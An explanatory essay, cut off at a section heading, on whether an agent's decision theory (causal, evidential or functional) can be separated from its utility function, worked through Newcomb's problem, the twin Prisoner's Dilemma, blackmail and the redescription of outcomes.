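# Whether an agent's decision theory can be separated from its utility function

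## What is a decision theory, and what is a utility function?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, or does choose, when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The usual model of an agent includes its beliefs, a utility function that represents what it wants, and a decision theory in the narrow sense, which is a rule for choosing an act based on those beliefs and wants. Most writers assume that one could change either the utility function or the decision theory without changing the other.

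Newcomb's problem casts some doubt on that assumption. The physicist William Newcomb invented it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed the agent's choice. She put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected one-boxing and left it empty otherwise. The agent knows all this, and the contents of the boxes can no longer change.

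Suppose Ruth and Daniel both face this problem and both take only box B. Ruth wants only money. She notices that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, treats her own choice as a sign of which group she belongs to, and leaves the thousand. Daniel thinks this reasoning is confused, since nothing he does now can change what is in the box. But he would be ashamed to take both boxes, and he would pay $1,500 to avoid the shame, so he also takes only box B.

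It is natural to say that Ruth differs from an ordinary two-boxer in how she reasons, and Daniel in what he wants. But these may not be two different things, since someone who saw only the choice could not tell Ruth from Daniel. If a suitably odd set of wants can stand in for any way of reasoning, saying that an agent has one decision theory rather than another may only be a choice about how to describe the agent. Otherwise, a complete list of an agent's wants and beliefs still leaves something out.

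### Wants, beliefs and the rule that joins them

A utility function assigns a number to each thing an agent might get, with higher numbers for what it wants more. In its plainest form, it is defined over outcomes, meaning whatever results from a choice, apart from how or why the agent made it. The numbers represent the agent's preferences between gambles as well as its ranking of outcomes. Suppose an agent gives $0 a utility of 0 and $1,000,000 a utility of 100, and is indifferent between $300,000 for certain and a coin toss that pays $1,000,000 or nothing. Then $300,000 has a utility of 50, the average utility of the coin toss. To keep the arithmetic simple, a dollar counts as one unit of utility in what follows, and a year in prison as minus one, for any agent that cares about nothing else.

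Daniel cares about something other than the money, so we need a separate term for the money itself. The material payoff is the money, prison years or offspring at stake, which may differ from what the agent wants. For Ruth, utility and material payoff are the same.

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A decision rule is a function from credences and utilities to an act. The main rules in dispute are causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). Roughly, under CDT an agent evaluates an act by what it would cause, under EDT by what it would be evidence for, and under FDT by what would follow if the agent's decision procedure output that act. EDT and FDT are non-causal theories because both take into account more than the act's causal effects.

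A disposition is a stable tendency to choose in a certain way across a range of decision problems, whatever produces it. Ruth and Daniel are both disposed to one-box when these sums are at stake. Someone who had sworn an oath to do so, or who just picks the box on the right, might have the same disposition.

### A standard or a procedure

"Decision theory" can also mean either a standard of right choice or a procedure for choosing, and much of the literature confuses the two. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* explains the difference with chess. The standard of success in chess is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would do badly. Good players follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, CDT can be a standard by which the rational act is the one whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, however the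 agent came to choose it. It can also be a procedure in which an agent lists its options, estimates what each would cause and takes the best.

An agent can meet a standard without ever having heard of it. A standard can even count against its own use as a procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a causal decision theorist may accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting the predictor, and still hold that one-boxing itself is irrational. (Whether a causal reasoner would go further and change its own theory is a separate matter.)

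Whether an agent's decision theory can be separated from its utility function is a question about the agent's decision procedure, or whatever in the agent does the same job, because a standard for evaluating decisions is not part of any agent. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the paper that set out FDT, presents its formulas both as advice to a reasoner and as an algorithm that a programmer could build into a machine. MacAskill objects, with some justification, that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle whether the theory evaluates acts, agents or procedures.

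Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, builds the procedural sense into the mathematics. Each agent in his model has a variable D for the decision theory it follows, a variable M for its picture of the world and a variable U for the utility it ends up with. He can then compare theories by imagining that education or policy imposes one value of D on a whole population while the equation for U stays the same. This setup is clean, but it assumes the separation in question, so it cannot be evidence for it.

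### Four decision problems

Newcomb's problem has these payoffs:

| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor's reliability is the probability *p* that she predicts correctly, whichever choice the agent makes. Yudkowsky and Soares set *p* at 0.99.

**The transparent Newcomb problem**, which comes from Gary Drescher, uses the same amounts of money, but the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor fills box B only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The case of interest is the one where the agent sees the million in box B.

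**The Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin** puts an agent and her exact psychological copy in separate cells. Each cares only about her own sentence, in years:

| | Twin stays silent | Twin confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 1 | 10 |
| Confess | 0 | 5 |

**Blackmail** involves a secret that would damage both the blackmailer and her victim if published. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and the blackmailer demands $1,000 to prevent it. She cannot call off the threat once she has made it, because a computer program will publish the secret unless the payment arrives. She therefore threatens only people who she predicts will pay. The victim has just received her letter. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz adds that the victim is certain never to be in such a position again, so refusing cannot earn him a useful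 reputation.

Schwarz presents the last three cases as ones in which, on the standard view in decision theory, an agent would be better off being irrational. For example, people known to refuse blackmail receive fewer blackmail letters. Advocates of FDT conclude that the standard view is wrong about which choices are rational, and that refusing blackmail is rational.

### What CDT and EDT recommend

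Both of the older theories tell an agent to maximise expected utility. To find the expected utility of an act, list the states the world might be in, multiply the utility of what the act yields in each state by a probability for that state, and add up the products. The disagreement is over which probability to use. For an act A:

EDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

CDT: EU(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

In the first formula, P(S | A) is the agent's credence in state S conditional on its doing A, so the act counts as evidence about the state. In the second, David Lewis's version, each K is a complete hypothesis about whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its act. The agent weights each K by its unconditional credence, so the act doesn't affect the weight. Other versions of CDT use the probability that S *would* hold if the agent *were* to do A. According to the Stanford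 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold, as those assumptions do in Newcomb's problem.

Take EDT first, at a reliability of 0.99.

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an EDT agent takes one box, by a wide margin. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure at one point. This is a slip, and their later calculation for FDT has the right number.) How good does the predictor have to be? For any *p*, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p*, and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000*p*, which comes to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*. One-boxing is better when

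1,000,000*p* > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*, that is, when *p* > 0.5005.

If the predictor's accuracy is 0.5005, both options have an expected value of $500,500. A predictor barely better than a coin flip is therefore enough to make one-boxing worth more in this calculation, because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

For CDT, let *q* be the agent's credence that box B is full. Her act has no effect on the contents, so *q* is the same in both calculations. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000*q* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is and however reliable the predictor is. A CDT agent who expects to two-box, and so thinks there is a 1% chance that the box is full, values two-boxing at $11,000, as an EDT agent does. But she values one-boxing at $10,000, while the EDT agent values it at $990,000.

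The two sides have disagreed for over fifty years. One-boxers point out that the stated goal is money and that they end up with more of it. Schwarz's course chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the causal side's best reply. In it, a friend who helped to fill the boxes can signal which choice will leave you richer. She will signal "take both" whatever is in box B. You know this in advance, so you may as well take both boxes even if she gives no signal, or if there is no such friend.

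The twin problem has the same structure, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. Confessing saves the agent one year if the twin stays silent and five years if the twin confesses, so a CDT agent confesses. An EDT agent's choice depends on how alike the two are. If the twin makes the same choice with probability 0.99, the expected sentence is 1.09 years for silence and 4.95 years for confessing. An EDT agent stays silent whenever the probability of a match is above 5/7, or about 0.71, which is a good deal higher than the threshold in Newcomb's problem.

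In the other two problems, the EDT agent makes the same choices as the CDT agent. She can already see the million or is already holding the letter, so her choice gives her no further evidence about either. She takes both visible boxes because that yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000, and she pays the blackmailer because that costs her $1,000 rather than $1,000,000.

EDT recommends one-boxing only if Ruth's choice gives her new evidence about her own beliefs and desires. Ellery Eells argued that an agent's beliefs and desires are the common cause of her choice and of the prediction. If she knows them well enough, she already has whatever evidence her choice could give her about box B. The two conditional probabilities are then equal, and EDT recommends two-boxing. An EDT agent's choice can therefore depend on how well she knows her own desires, so her decision rule and her desires are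 less neatly separated than the formulas suggest.

### FDT in words

Under both FDT and CDT, an agent should consider what depends on its choice, but the two theories define that choice differently. A CDT agent imagines a change in its physical act at that moment, while an FDT agent imagines a change in the output of its decision procedure. The FDT agent then carries that change through to every place where someone or something runs or predicts the procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer to 6288 + 1048 while the other's answer stays the same.

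In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent corresponds to the second calculator. The FDT agent supposes that her procedure outputs "one box" and concludes that the predictor very probably foresaw it. She calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The two theories disagree when a correlation is merely statistical. Suppose that a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself does no harm. EDT, at least without Eells's argument, recommends giving up cigarettes. FDT does not, because a gene neither runs nor predicts anyone's decision procedure.

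FDT is more surprising when the agent already knows what the boxes contain. An FDT agent who sees that two transparent boxes are both full still takes only the million and leaves the $1,000, because she compares what would probably have happened under each output of her procedure. If it outputs one-boxing, she has a 0.99 chance of finding the million and taking it, and a 0.01 chance that the predictor errs and she gets only the $1,000, for an average of $990,010. If it outputs two-boxing, the average is $11,000.

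She refuses the blackmailer on the same grounds, but only if the blackmailer is very good at predicting whether she would pay. A policy of paying costs $1,000, while refusing costs, on average, $1,000,000 times the chance that the blackmailer wrongly takes her for a payer. Refusing is therefore better only when that chance is below one in a thousand. An FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who misjudges one refuser in a hundred.

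| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, *p* = 0.99 | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Transparent version, both boxes full | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | confess | stay silent | stay silent |
| Blackmail, near-perfect predictor | pay | pay | refuse |

The first two rows explain something Schwarz noticed when he taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates. Few of the one-boxers reasoned as EDT does. Many agreed, after some discussion, that their argument also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes, where EDT recommends two-boxing. So even people who all just want the money can make the same choice through different reasoning.

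FDT is less fully developed than its rivals. It requires supposing that a fixed procedure has an output other than its actual one, which is a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this, and Schwarz doubts that it is compatible with ordinary probability theory. MacAskill also objects to FDT's verdicts. In his main example, a bomb sits in plain view in the left-hand box, the right-hand box costs $100, and a predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has left a note saying that she expected the agent to go right. FDT recommends taking the left-hand box. MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. A foreign calculator that puts a minus sign wherever ours has none may be computing something different, or it may just use the sign differently. This worry extends well beyond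 FDT, because attributing any decision procedure to an agent requires some such fact.

### Where value attaches: Savage and Jeffrey

In the formulas above, u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S. Decision theorists have two standard answers to the question of what exactly has that utility, and the relation between wants and rules looks different under each.

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) distinguishes states, outcomes and acts. States are ways the world might be, outside the agent's control, and outcomes are what the agent ends up with. An act is just a function from states to outcomes. One-boxing, for example, is the function that gives a million if box B is full and nothing if it is empty. Savage assigns probabilities only to states and utilities only to outcomes. An act's value is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities,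 so the theory cannot represent an agent's liking or disliking the act itself.

Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), put everything into one category. Credence and desirability both attach to propositions, and "I take one box" is a proposition just as much as "box B is full". His central axiom fixes the desirability of any proposition A as a weighted average over the ways in which it could be true:

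Des(A) = Σ P(S | A) × Des(A and S)

This is EDT's formula. For Ruth, "I take one box" has a desirability of 990,000, and "I take both boxes" has a desirability of 11,000. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that a defender of CDT who accepts the axiom has to say that a rational agent sometimes picks the less desirable of two acts.

Jeffrey's scheme can easily represent Daniel's shame. He gives every proposition in which he takes both boxes a desirability 1,500 lower than Ruth would. In Savage's scheme the shame has to be part of the outcome, so "$1,000" becomes "$1,000 and ashamed of myself". This is a fine-grained outcome, one whose description includes the act, the alternatives or the circumstances of the choice. CDT then favors one-boxing by $500 at every credence *q*, just as it favors two-boxing by $1,000 at every credence for someone who wants only money. How far such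 redescription can go is a separate question.

Jeffrey's scheme has the opposite difficulty. If "what Ruth wants" means the desirability of her acts, then she wants to take one box, and her wants already reflect her way of reasoning. The remedy is to consider only complete descriptions of how things might turn out, which settle everything she cares about. Among these, Ruth values only money, as any greedy two-boxer does. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who drew the modern distinction between CDT and EDT in 1978, took this approach, deriving both an act's evidential value and its causal utility from one assessment of maximally specific outcomes. James Joyce, whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote with approval, concludes that decision theories are not rival theories of value and differ only in the epistemic perspective from which an agent evaluates its acts. On this view, we can separate the two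 simply by holding the assessment of outcomes fixed and changing the rule. But a maximally specific outcome includes the act that led to it, and the method allows an agent to care about that act, as Daniel does, or to care about it in just the way that would make a causal reasoner choose as Ruth does.

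## Can a utility function reproduce the choices of any decision theory?

A utility function can reproduce the choices of almost any decision theory, provided that outcomes can include enough detail. If a theory gives every act a score, some utility function would lead a causal reasoner to choose as that theory recommends. To copy EDT, however, the function must either change whenever the agent's credences change or treat those credences as part of the outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether such a function still describes anything the agent wants.

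### If only money counts

Let u be any utility function that depends only on how much money the agent ends up with, and that rises as the amount rises. As before, *q* is the agent's credence that box B is full. For a causal reasoner, the advantage of taking both boxes is

EU(two) − EU(one) = *q* × [u($1,001,000) − u($1,000,000)] + (1 − *q*) × [u($1,000) − u($0)].

Both brackets are positive because u increases with money, so the causal reasoner takes both boxes at every credence. The shape of u, such as how little an extra thousand adds to a million, affects the size of the advantage but never its sign. By the same reasoning, a causal reasoner in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma confesses under any utility function that depends only on its own sentence and falls as the sentence gets longer.

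The argument depends on the assumption that utility rises with money. Suppose a causal reasoner needs exactly $1,000,000, has no use for any other sum, and cannot throw money away. He will take only box B as long as he sees any chance that it is full, because taking both boxes never yields exactly $1,000,000. His utility function is over money alone, but hardly anyone has one like it.

### A price on leaving the thousand

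Now let the agent value leaving the thousand behind at *b* dollars, on top of whatever money it gets. For a causal reasoner,

EU(one) = 1,000,000*q* + *b*

EU(two) = 1,000,000*q* + 1,000.

The term in *q* is the same on both lines, so the agent takes one box whenever *b* is greater than 1,000. Daniel's *b* is 1,500 because of his shame. The calculation would be the same if the 1,500 came from pride or from a moral concern like that of *homo moralis*, an agent whose utility mixes its own payoff with the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does.

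This calculation doesn't include the predictor's reliability, so Daniel's choices don't always match Ruth's. He leaves the thousand even if the predictor just tosses a coin, whereas Ruth would then take both boxes. He leaves it even if he can see that box B is empty. But he would take both boxes if the transparent one held $2,000, while Ruth, facing a predictor with a reliability of 0.99, would leave any sum below $980,000. A fixed *b* therefore reproduces EDT's choice in one problem but not in these variations of it.

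### Copying EDT exactly

A causal reasoner can match Ruth everywhere if its utilities are her theory's own results. Write V(A) for the value that EDT gives to act A when the agent's utility function is u. Now define a new utility function, u\*, which gives act A the utility V(A) under every hypothesis K about what depends on the act. A causal reasoner with this function computes

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × u\*(A, K) = V(A) × Σ P(K) = V(A),

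because the probabilities of the hypotheses add up to 1. It therefore ranks every act just as an EDT agent with the original u would. In Newcomb's problem at a reliability of 0.99, u\* gives one-boxing a utility of 990,000 whether box B turns out to be full or empty, and two-boxing a utility of 11,000. The usual definition of an outcome allows this. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires only that an act and a state together settle the outcome, and that each outcome have a uniform utility.

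The same construction works for FDT. If we replace V with FDT's values, a causal reasoner that can see both a million dollars and a thousand dollars will take the million and leave the thousand. The construction also works in reverse. If we set the utility of each act to its causal expected utility, an EDT agent will take both boxes. The construction therefore gives no reason to think that everyone is "really" a causal reasoner with unusual tastes, since it equally supports the claim that everyone is an evidential reasoner with unusual tastes.

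An agent with u\* is very odd, because it does not care whether there is any money in the box. There is a less odd version in which the agent still values money as Ruth does and also puts a price *b* on leaving the thousand. How large must *b* be? EDT values one-boxing above two-boxing by 2,000,000*p* − 1,001,000, where *p* is the reliability. A causal reasoner who cares only about money values it at 1,000 less than two-boxing. To close the gap,

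*b* = 1,000,000 × (2*p* − 1).

| Reliability *p* | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both boxes | *b* needed to copy EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $980,000 |
| 0.75 | $750,000 | $251,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $0 |

Suppose Ruth learns that the predictor is now right only half the time. She switches to taking both boxes, since EDT now values that at $501,000 and taking one box at $500,000. Her wants haven't changed. But the numbers in u\* were calculated by EDT from the predictor's old accuracy, so a causal reasoner that kept u\* would still compare 990,000 with 11,000 and take one box. To match Ruth's choices, it would need new utilities every time she got relevant news. Normally, news changes an agent's credences and leaves its basic wants alone, which is much of the reason for having separate credence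 and utility functions.

The utility function becomes fixed again if each outcome includes the predictor's reliability, *p*. Taking one box when the predictor is right 99% of the time then counts as a different outcome from taking one box when the predictor is right half the time. For every value of *p*, the utility of taking one box is 1,000,000*p* and the utility of taking both is 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*. News about the predictor now changes only the agent's credences about which outcome it will get. The function also handles uncertainty about the predictor's reliability. If the agent thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.5, one-boxing is worth $745,000 on average and two-boxing $256,000. EDT gives the same figures, as long as the choice is not itself evidence about the predictor's reliability.

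This repair has a substantial drawback. An EDT agent chooses using her own conditional credences, which can differ from the predictor's track record. Eells argues that an EDT agent who knows her own desires well enough takes both boxes even when the predictor is right 99% of the time. To copy her choices, the causal reasoner would have to include what she believed when she chose in its description of outcomes, and care about those beliefs.

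The formulas also cover only Newcomb's problem with these sums of money. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcomes would have to include how alike the prisoners are, and other problems would require other details. For a single utility function to copy EDT everywhere, each outcome would have to include a full description of the decision problem. The function would then be a table of the values EDT gives to every act in every problem. No outcome would occur in two different problems, so we could infer nothing about the agent's utilities in one problem from its utilities in another.

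### How finely may outcomes be described?

Most decision theorists accept that the description of an outcome should include some detail about the circumstances. Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, a survey of the field, illustrates why with John Broome's example of Maurice. Maurice prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, because Rome bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he does not want to be a coward. No utility function over the three options fits these circular preferences, yet they are easy to understand. The circularity disappears if staying at home after turning down the mountains counts as a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

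The economist Amartya Sen found a similar pattern in good manners. A polite guest takes nothing when there is one apple left in the bowl but takes an apple when there are two, so whether she chooses an apple over nothing depends on the menu. Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to do. Daniel's preference also depends on the menu, because he can be proud of leaving a thousand dollars behind only if someone has offered it to him.

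Buchak argues that expected utility theory becomes trivial if there is no limit on how finely outcomes can be described. If every outcome includes the alternative that the agent rejected, no outcome occurs in more than one choice that the agent could face. Maurice, for instance, could never choose between staying home after turning down Rome and staying home after turning down the mountains. Broome calls preferences between such options "non-practical". If a theorist may assign these preferences however she likes, every possible pattern of choices maximises expected utility. She then cannot distinguish an agent who tries to maximise expected utility and fails from one who is aiming at something else. The same choices will also fit many incompatible sets of beliefs and desires, so attributing any one of them to the agent tells us little.

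In a chapter on redescription in *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends a restriction on outcomes. She thinks that reasonable people can care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as how widely its possible results are spread, and she changes the rule for evaluating gambles to account for them. If a gamble's riskiness could be included in its outcomes, the ordinary rule would be enough, so she has a further reason to want the restriction.

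Schwarz replies to that chapter in a blog post, *Localism in decision theory*. He uses "localism" for the view that outcomes may include things like money or well-being but not the act that led to them, the state in which the agent acted, or the alternatives. He grants that any behaviour could be rational without this restriction, but thinks decision theory loses little as a result. Given an agent's beliefs and desires, the theory still settles what she should choose, and it still rules out some combinations of preferences. It no longer rules out patterns of choice by themselves, but Schwarz does not think it should. If someone's basic desire is to choose A in one problem and B in another, then doing so is the right way to satisfy it. In his course notes, Schwarz accepts that any behaviour can fit the theory and writes that "this is as it should be".

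One worry is that too many sets of beliefs and desires would fit the same choices. He replies that nobody seriously expects choices alone to determine an agent's beliefs and desires, since what an agent believes also depends on what it perceives, for example. He adds that localism draws the line in a strange place, because it permits a basic desire for a number of dollars divisible by 217 but excludes a desire to keep one's integrity.

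Schwarz has the stronger argument about rationality. Daniel's shame is not irrational, and a theory that could not represent it would be worse. But Schwarz's defense depends on the agent having definite desires that are not just a summary of its choices. If the agent has such desires, u\* does not correctly describe Ruth, who has no desire to leave a thousand dollars behind and no interest in a predictor's track record for its own sake. A liberal view of outcomes lets a causal reasoner with strange enough desires choose as Ruth does, but that does not show that Ruth is such a reasoner.

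Several philosophers have proposed rules that allow Maurice's distinctions without allowing every distinction, and Buchak compares three of them:

- Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- James Dreier counts them as different only if the agent does prefer one to the other.
- Philip Pettit counts them as different only if they differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid.

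Daniel's shame easily passes Dreier's and Pettit's tests, and it passes Broome's if it is reasonable to be ashamed of taking both boxes. The utilities that would turn Ruth into a causal reasoner fail Dreier's and Pettit's tests, because she values a million dollars the same wherever it came from. They probably fail Broome's too, because it is hard to think of a reason to prefer a million dollars from a reliable predictor to the same amount from someone who tossed a coin.

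Any of these rules would stop us from automatically redescribing one decision theory as another, but to apply them we need more information than the agent's choices give us. Dreier's and Pettit's rules require knowledge of the agent's mind. Broome's requires a theory of which preferences are reasonable. David Hume held that reason cannot criticise our basic desires, and his followers deny that such a theory exists. Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin, whom Schwarz also names as opponents, argue against every kind of redescription.

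### Recasting moral theories

Moral philosophers have had much the same argument. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome. To "consequentialise" a rival theory is to rank outcomes so that choosing the best one always gives the rival's verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the motive is to keep what is attractive about consequentialism while avoiding the implications that many people find unacceptable in utilitarianism, its best-known form.

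To reproduce an absolute ban on lying, a utility function has to rank outcomes relative to the agent, so that my lies count against my outcomes in a way that yours do not. If it only ranked outcomes with more lies as worse, I would have to tell one lie to prevent two by other people. The ranking also has to be relative to the time, or I would have to lie today to keep myself from lying twice tomorrow. Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes the result, roughly, as each agent giving infinite disvalue to her own lies. Infinite disvalue works badly under uncertainty, because an act with a one-in-a-million chance of leading me to lie has the same expected value as a certain lie, minus infinity.

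Dreier claims that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about the status of every act. Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, denies that every moral theory has one. He points out that if they all did, consequentialism would have no content. He defines consequentialism strictly, as maximising the good, and breaks the definition down into three conditions, which he calls agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas, and dominance. Each is violated by at least one moral theory.

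Agent neutrality requires one ranking of outcomes for everybody. The ban on lying violates this requirement because each agent has to give special weight to her own lies. Dominance requires, roughly, that a theory's verdicts about different sets of options fit together into one ranking, and the polite guest's choices don't. Someone who accepts agent-relative value and fine-grained outcomes can get around both requirements, and can fairly say that Brown's definition is too strict.

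Moral dilemmas are a more serious obstacle. Suppose a theory says that a woman who has made two incompatible promises acts wrongly whichever one she breaks. No assignment of values to outcomes can reproduce this verdict, because at least one of finitely many options must have the highest value, and maximising permits choosing it.

The same obstacle limits what u\* can do. Some decision theorists require a choice to be ratifiable, which means that it must still look best supposing the agent has chosen it. In one example, a traveller learns that Death has predicted whether he will visit Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for him there. Whichever city he settles on, he has reason to think that Death is there and to prefer the other, so neither choice is ratifiable. A theory that forbids every unratifiable choice therefore forbids both, but no utility function rules out both for a maximiser. A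 utility function can reproduce a theory's choices only if the theory always permits at least one option.

The moral and decision-theoretic cases also differ in that new evidence about what will happen changes the value that u\* gives to one-boxing, but not the disvalue of a lie. So if consequentialising a moral theory seems to leave too little of the original, copying EDT with u\* should seem worse.

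### Utility over states, observations, actions or internal states

Another way to limit redescription is to specify which part of the world the utility function may depend on. In one model, an agent repeatedly receives an observation from its environment, updates an internal state such as a memory, and acts, which changes the environment. Its utility function might depend on its observations, its actions, its internal states, the state of the environment, or some combination of these.

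Some behaviour is incompatible with some of these options. Suppose the environment is just a light switch, and at each step the agent can flip it or leave it alone. One agent flips it every time. If it cared only about the switch's position and preferred one position to the other, it would stop flipping once the switch was in that position. So its utility function does not depend on the state of the environment alone. A utility function over actions that gives flipping a high value fits its behaviour. A second agent flips the switch only when it is off. A preference for "on" explains this, but a utility function over actions alone cannot, because the same action would be best every time.

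| Behaviour | What the agent's utility cannot depend on alone |
|---|---|
| Keeps changing the environment back and forth, though it could keep it in any of those states | States of the environment |
| Acts differently at different times, with the same actions available | Actions |
| Keeps going through the same cycle of observations, though it could hold on to any of them | Observations |
| Keeps going through the same cycle of internal states, though it could stay in any of them | Internal states |

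These results assume that the state does not include the time. If it does, a preference for the light to be on at even-numbered steps and off at odd-numbered ones explains the agent that always flips the switch.

They also assume that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. Suppose a utility function gives every outcome the same value, such as zero. Every act then has an expected utility of zero under CDT, EDT and FDT, so every act is among the best and the function is compatible with any behaviour. Seeing the agent pay for what it chooses does not rule the function out, since an agent with this function is indifferent to the payment as well. We can exclude the function by requiring the chosen act to be strictly better than the alternatives, but this is an assumption about the agent's preferences that its choices alone cannot confirm.

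A utility function over internal states and actions together can meet even that requirement. For any procedure that selects one action for each internal state, we can assign a utility of 1 to doing what the procedure selects in that state and 0 to doing anything else. An agent that follows the procedure then gets the highest possible utility at every step, and gets less whenever it departs from the procedure. This is u\* in another form, with Ruth's credences stored in the internal state. It works because a decision procedure is a mapping from internal states to actions, which a utility function over both can encode. A utility function over states of the environment alone cannot reproduce every procedure, so it is informative to say that an agent maximises one.

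### Attitudes to risk

So far, every agent has evaluated gambles by their expected utility, whatever it supposes when considering an act. Buchak's own theory changes the way of evaluating gambles. Suppose that a gamble yields a good outcome with probability *p* and a bad one otherwise. Its value in her theory is

u(bad) + r(*p*) × [u(good) − u(bad)].

The function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(*p*) = *p*, the agent maximizes ordinary expected utility. If r(*p*) = *p*², the agent is cautious, and a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's utility.

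When this is combined with different ways of supposing an act, attitudes to risk can change an EDT agent's choice in Newcomb's problem but not a causal reasoner's. For a causal reasoner, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × r(*q*) and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, so it takes both boxes whatever its attitude to risk, provided that utility depends only on money and rises with it. For an EDT agent with r(*p*) = *p*² and a reliability of 0.99, one-boxing is worth $980,100 and two-boxing $1,100, so it takes one box. But if the agent is extremely cautious, with r(*p*) = *p*⁷⁰⁰, a 99% chance of $1,000,000 is worth less than a sure $1,000, so it takes both boxes, as a causal reasoner would.

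An agent's attitude to risk and its way of supposing an act constrain each other once we require the agent to meet some further standard. Without that requirement, it may seem that we can combine any attitude to risk with any way of supposing an act. Joyce's work encourages this idea because, as Buchak notes, he proved a single representation theorem (a result that connects patterns of preference with utilities and credences) for both the evidential and causal versions of expected utility theory.

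One such standard is that an agent should never pay to avoid free information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ordinary expected utility maximiser meets it, assuming that neither looking nor acting has any bearing on the facts in question. The proof works because an agent can always do what it would have done without the information, so learning can't make it worse off on average.

EDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem. Suppose Ruth, who follows EDT, can look into box B before she chooses. She knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and that the predictor has very probably foreseen this. She therefore expects $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $979,000 to keep the box closed. A causal reasoner who maximises expected money would take both boxes either way, and would pay nothing to keep it closed.

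A cautious attitude to risk causes the same failure in a problem with no predictor. Suppose an agent gets $100 if a fair coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets the option it has chosen, either $70 for certain or an 80% chance of $100. Let r(*p*) = *p*², and let utility equal money. If the agent has to choose without knowing how the coin landed, the risky option gives it a 90% chance of $100 overall, which is worth $81, and the safe option is worth $77.50, so it takes the risk. But if it learns that the coin landed heads, the 80% chance is worth only $64 to it, and it takes the $70. Foreseeing this, it values the whole arrangement at $77.50 if it will be told the result before choosing and at $81 otherwise, so it would pay up to $3.50 not to know. Buchak cites a general result of this kind by Peter Wakker, who showed that violating one of the axioms of expected utility theory leads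 an agent to avoid some free information.

So whether an agent will avoid free information depends on how it evaluates gambles, what it supposes when it considers an act, and whether it can commit itself in advance. The cautious agent loses nothing by hearing the result if it can bind itself to take the risk whatever it hears. Ruth likewise loses nothing by looking if she can bind herself to take one box whatever she sees, unless the predictor treats people who look differently from people who don't.

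These constraints are all conditional. Peter Hammond, for example, argued that an agent that values acts only for their consequences must obey the axioms of expected utility theory. But his argument requires the agent to treat the same remaining choice the same way regardless of what came before, and the cautious agent can reject that requirement. An agent can combine any attitude to risk with any way of supposing that it performs an act, and some of these agents will pay to avoid information.

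## Can altruism, pride or morality stand in for a non-causal theory?

Altruism, pride and morality can each lead a causal reasoner to some of the choices that EDT or FDT recommends, but none does so in every standard problem. Morality comes closest, since economists have a model of it with the same formula as EDT when two people in the same position face each other. Other writers think people who cooperate in this way differ from selfish people in how they reason, and that no change in what people want would capture the difference.

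### A causal reasoner with different desires

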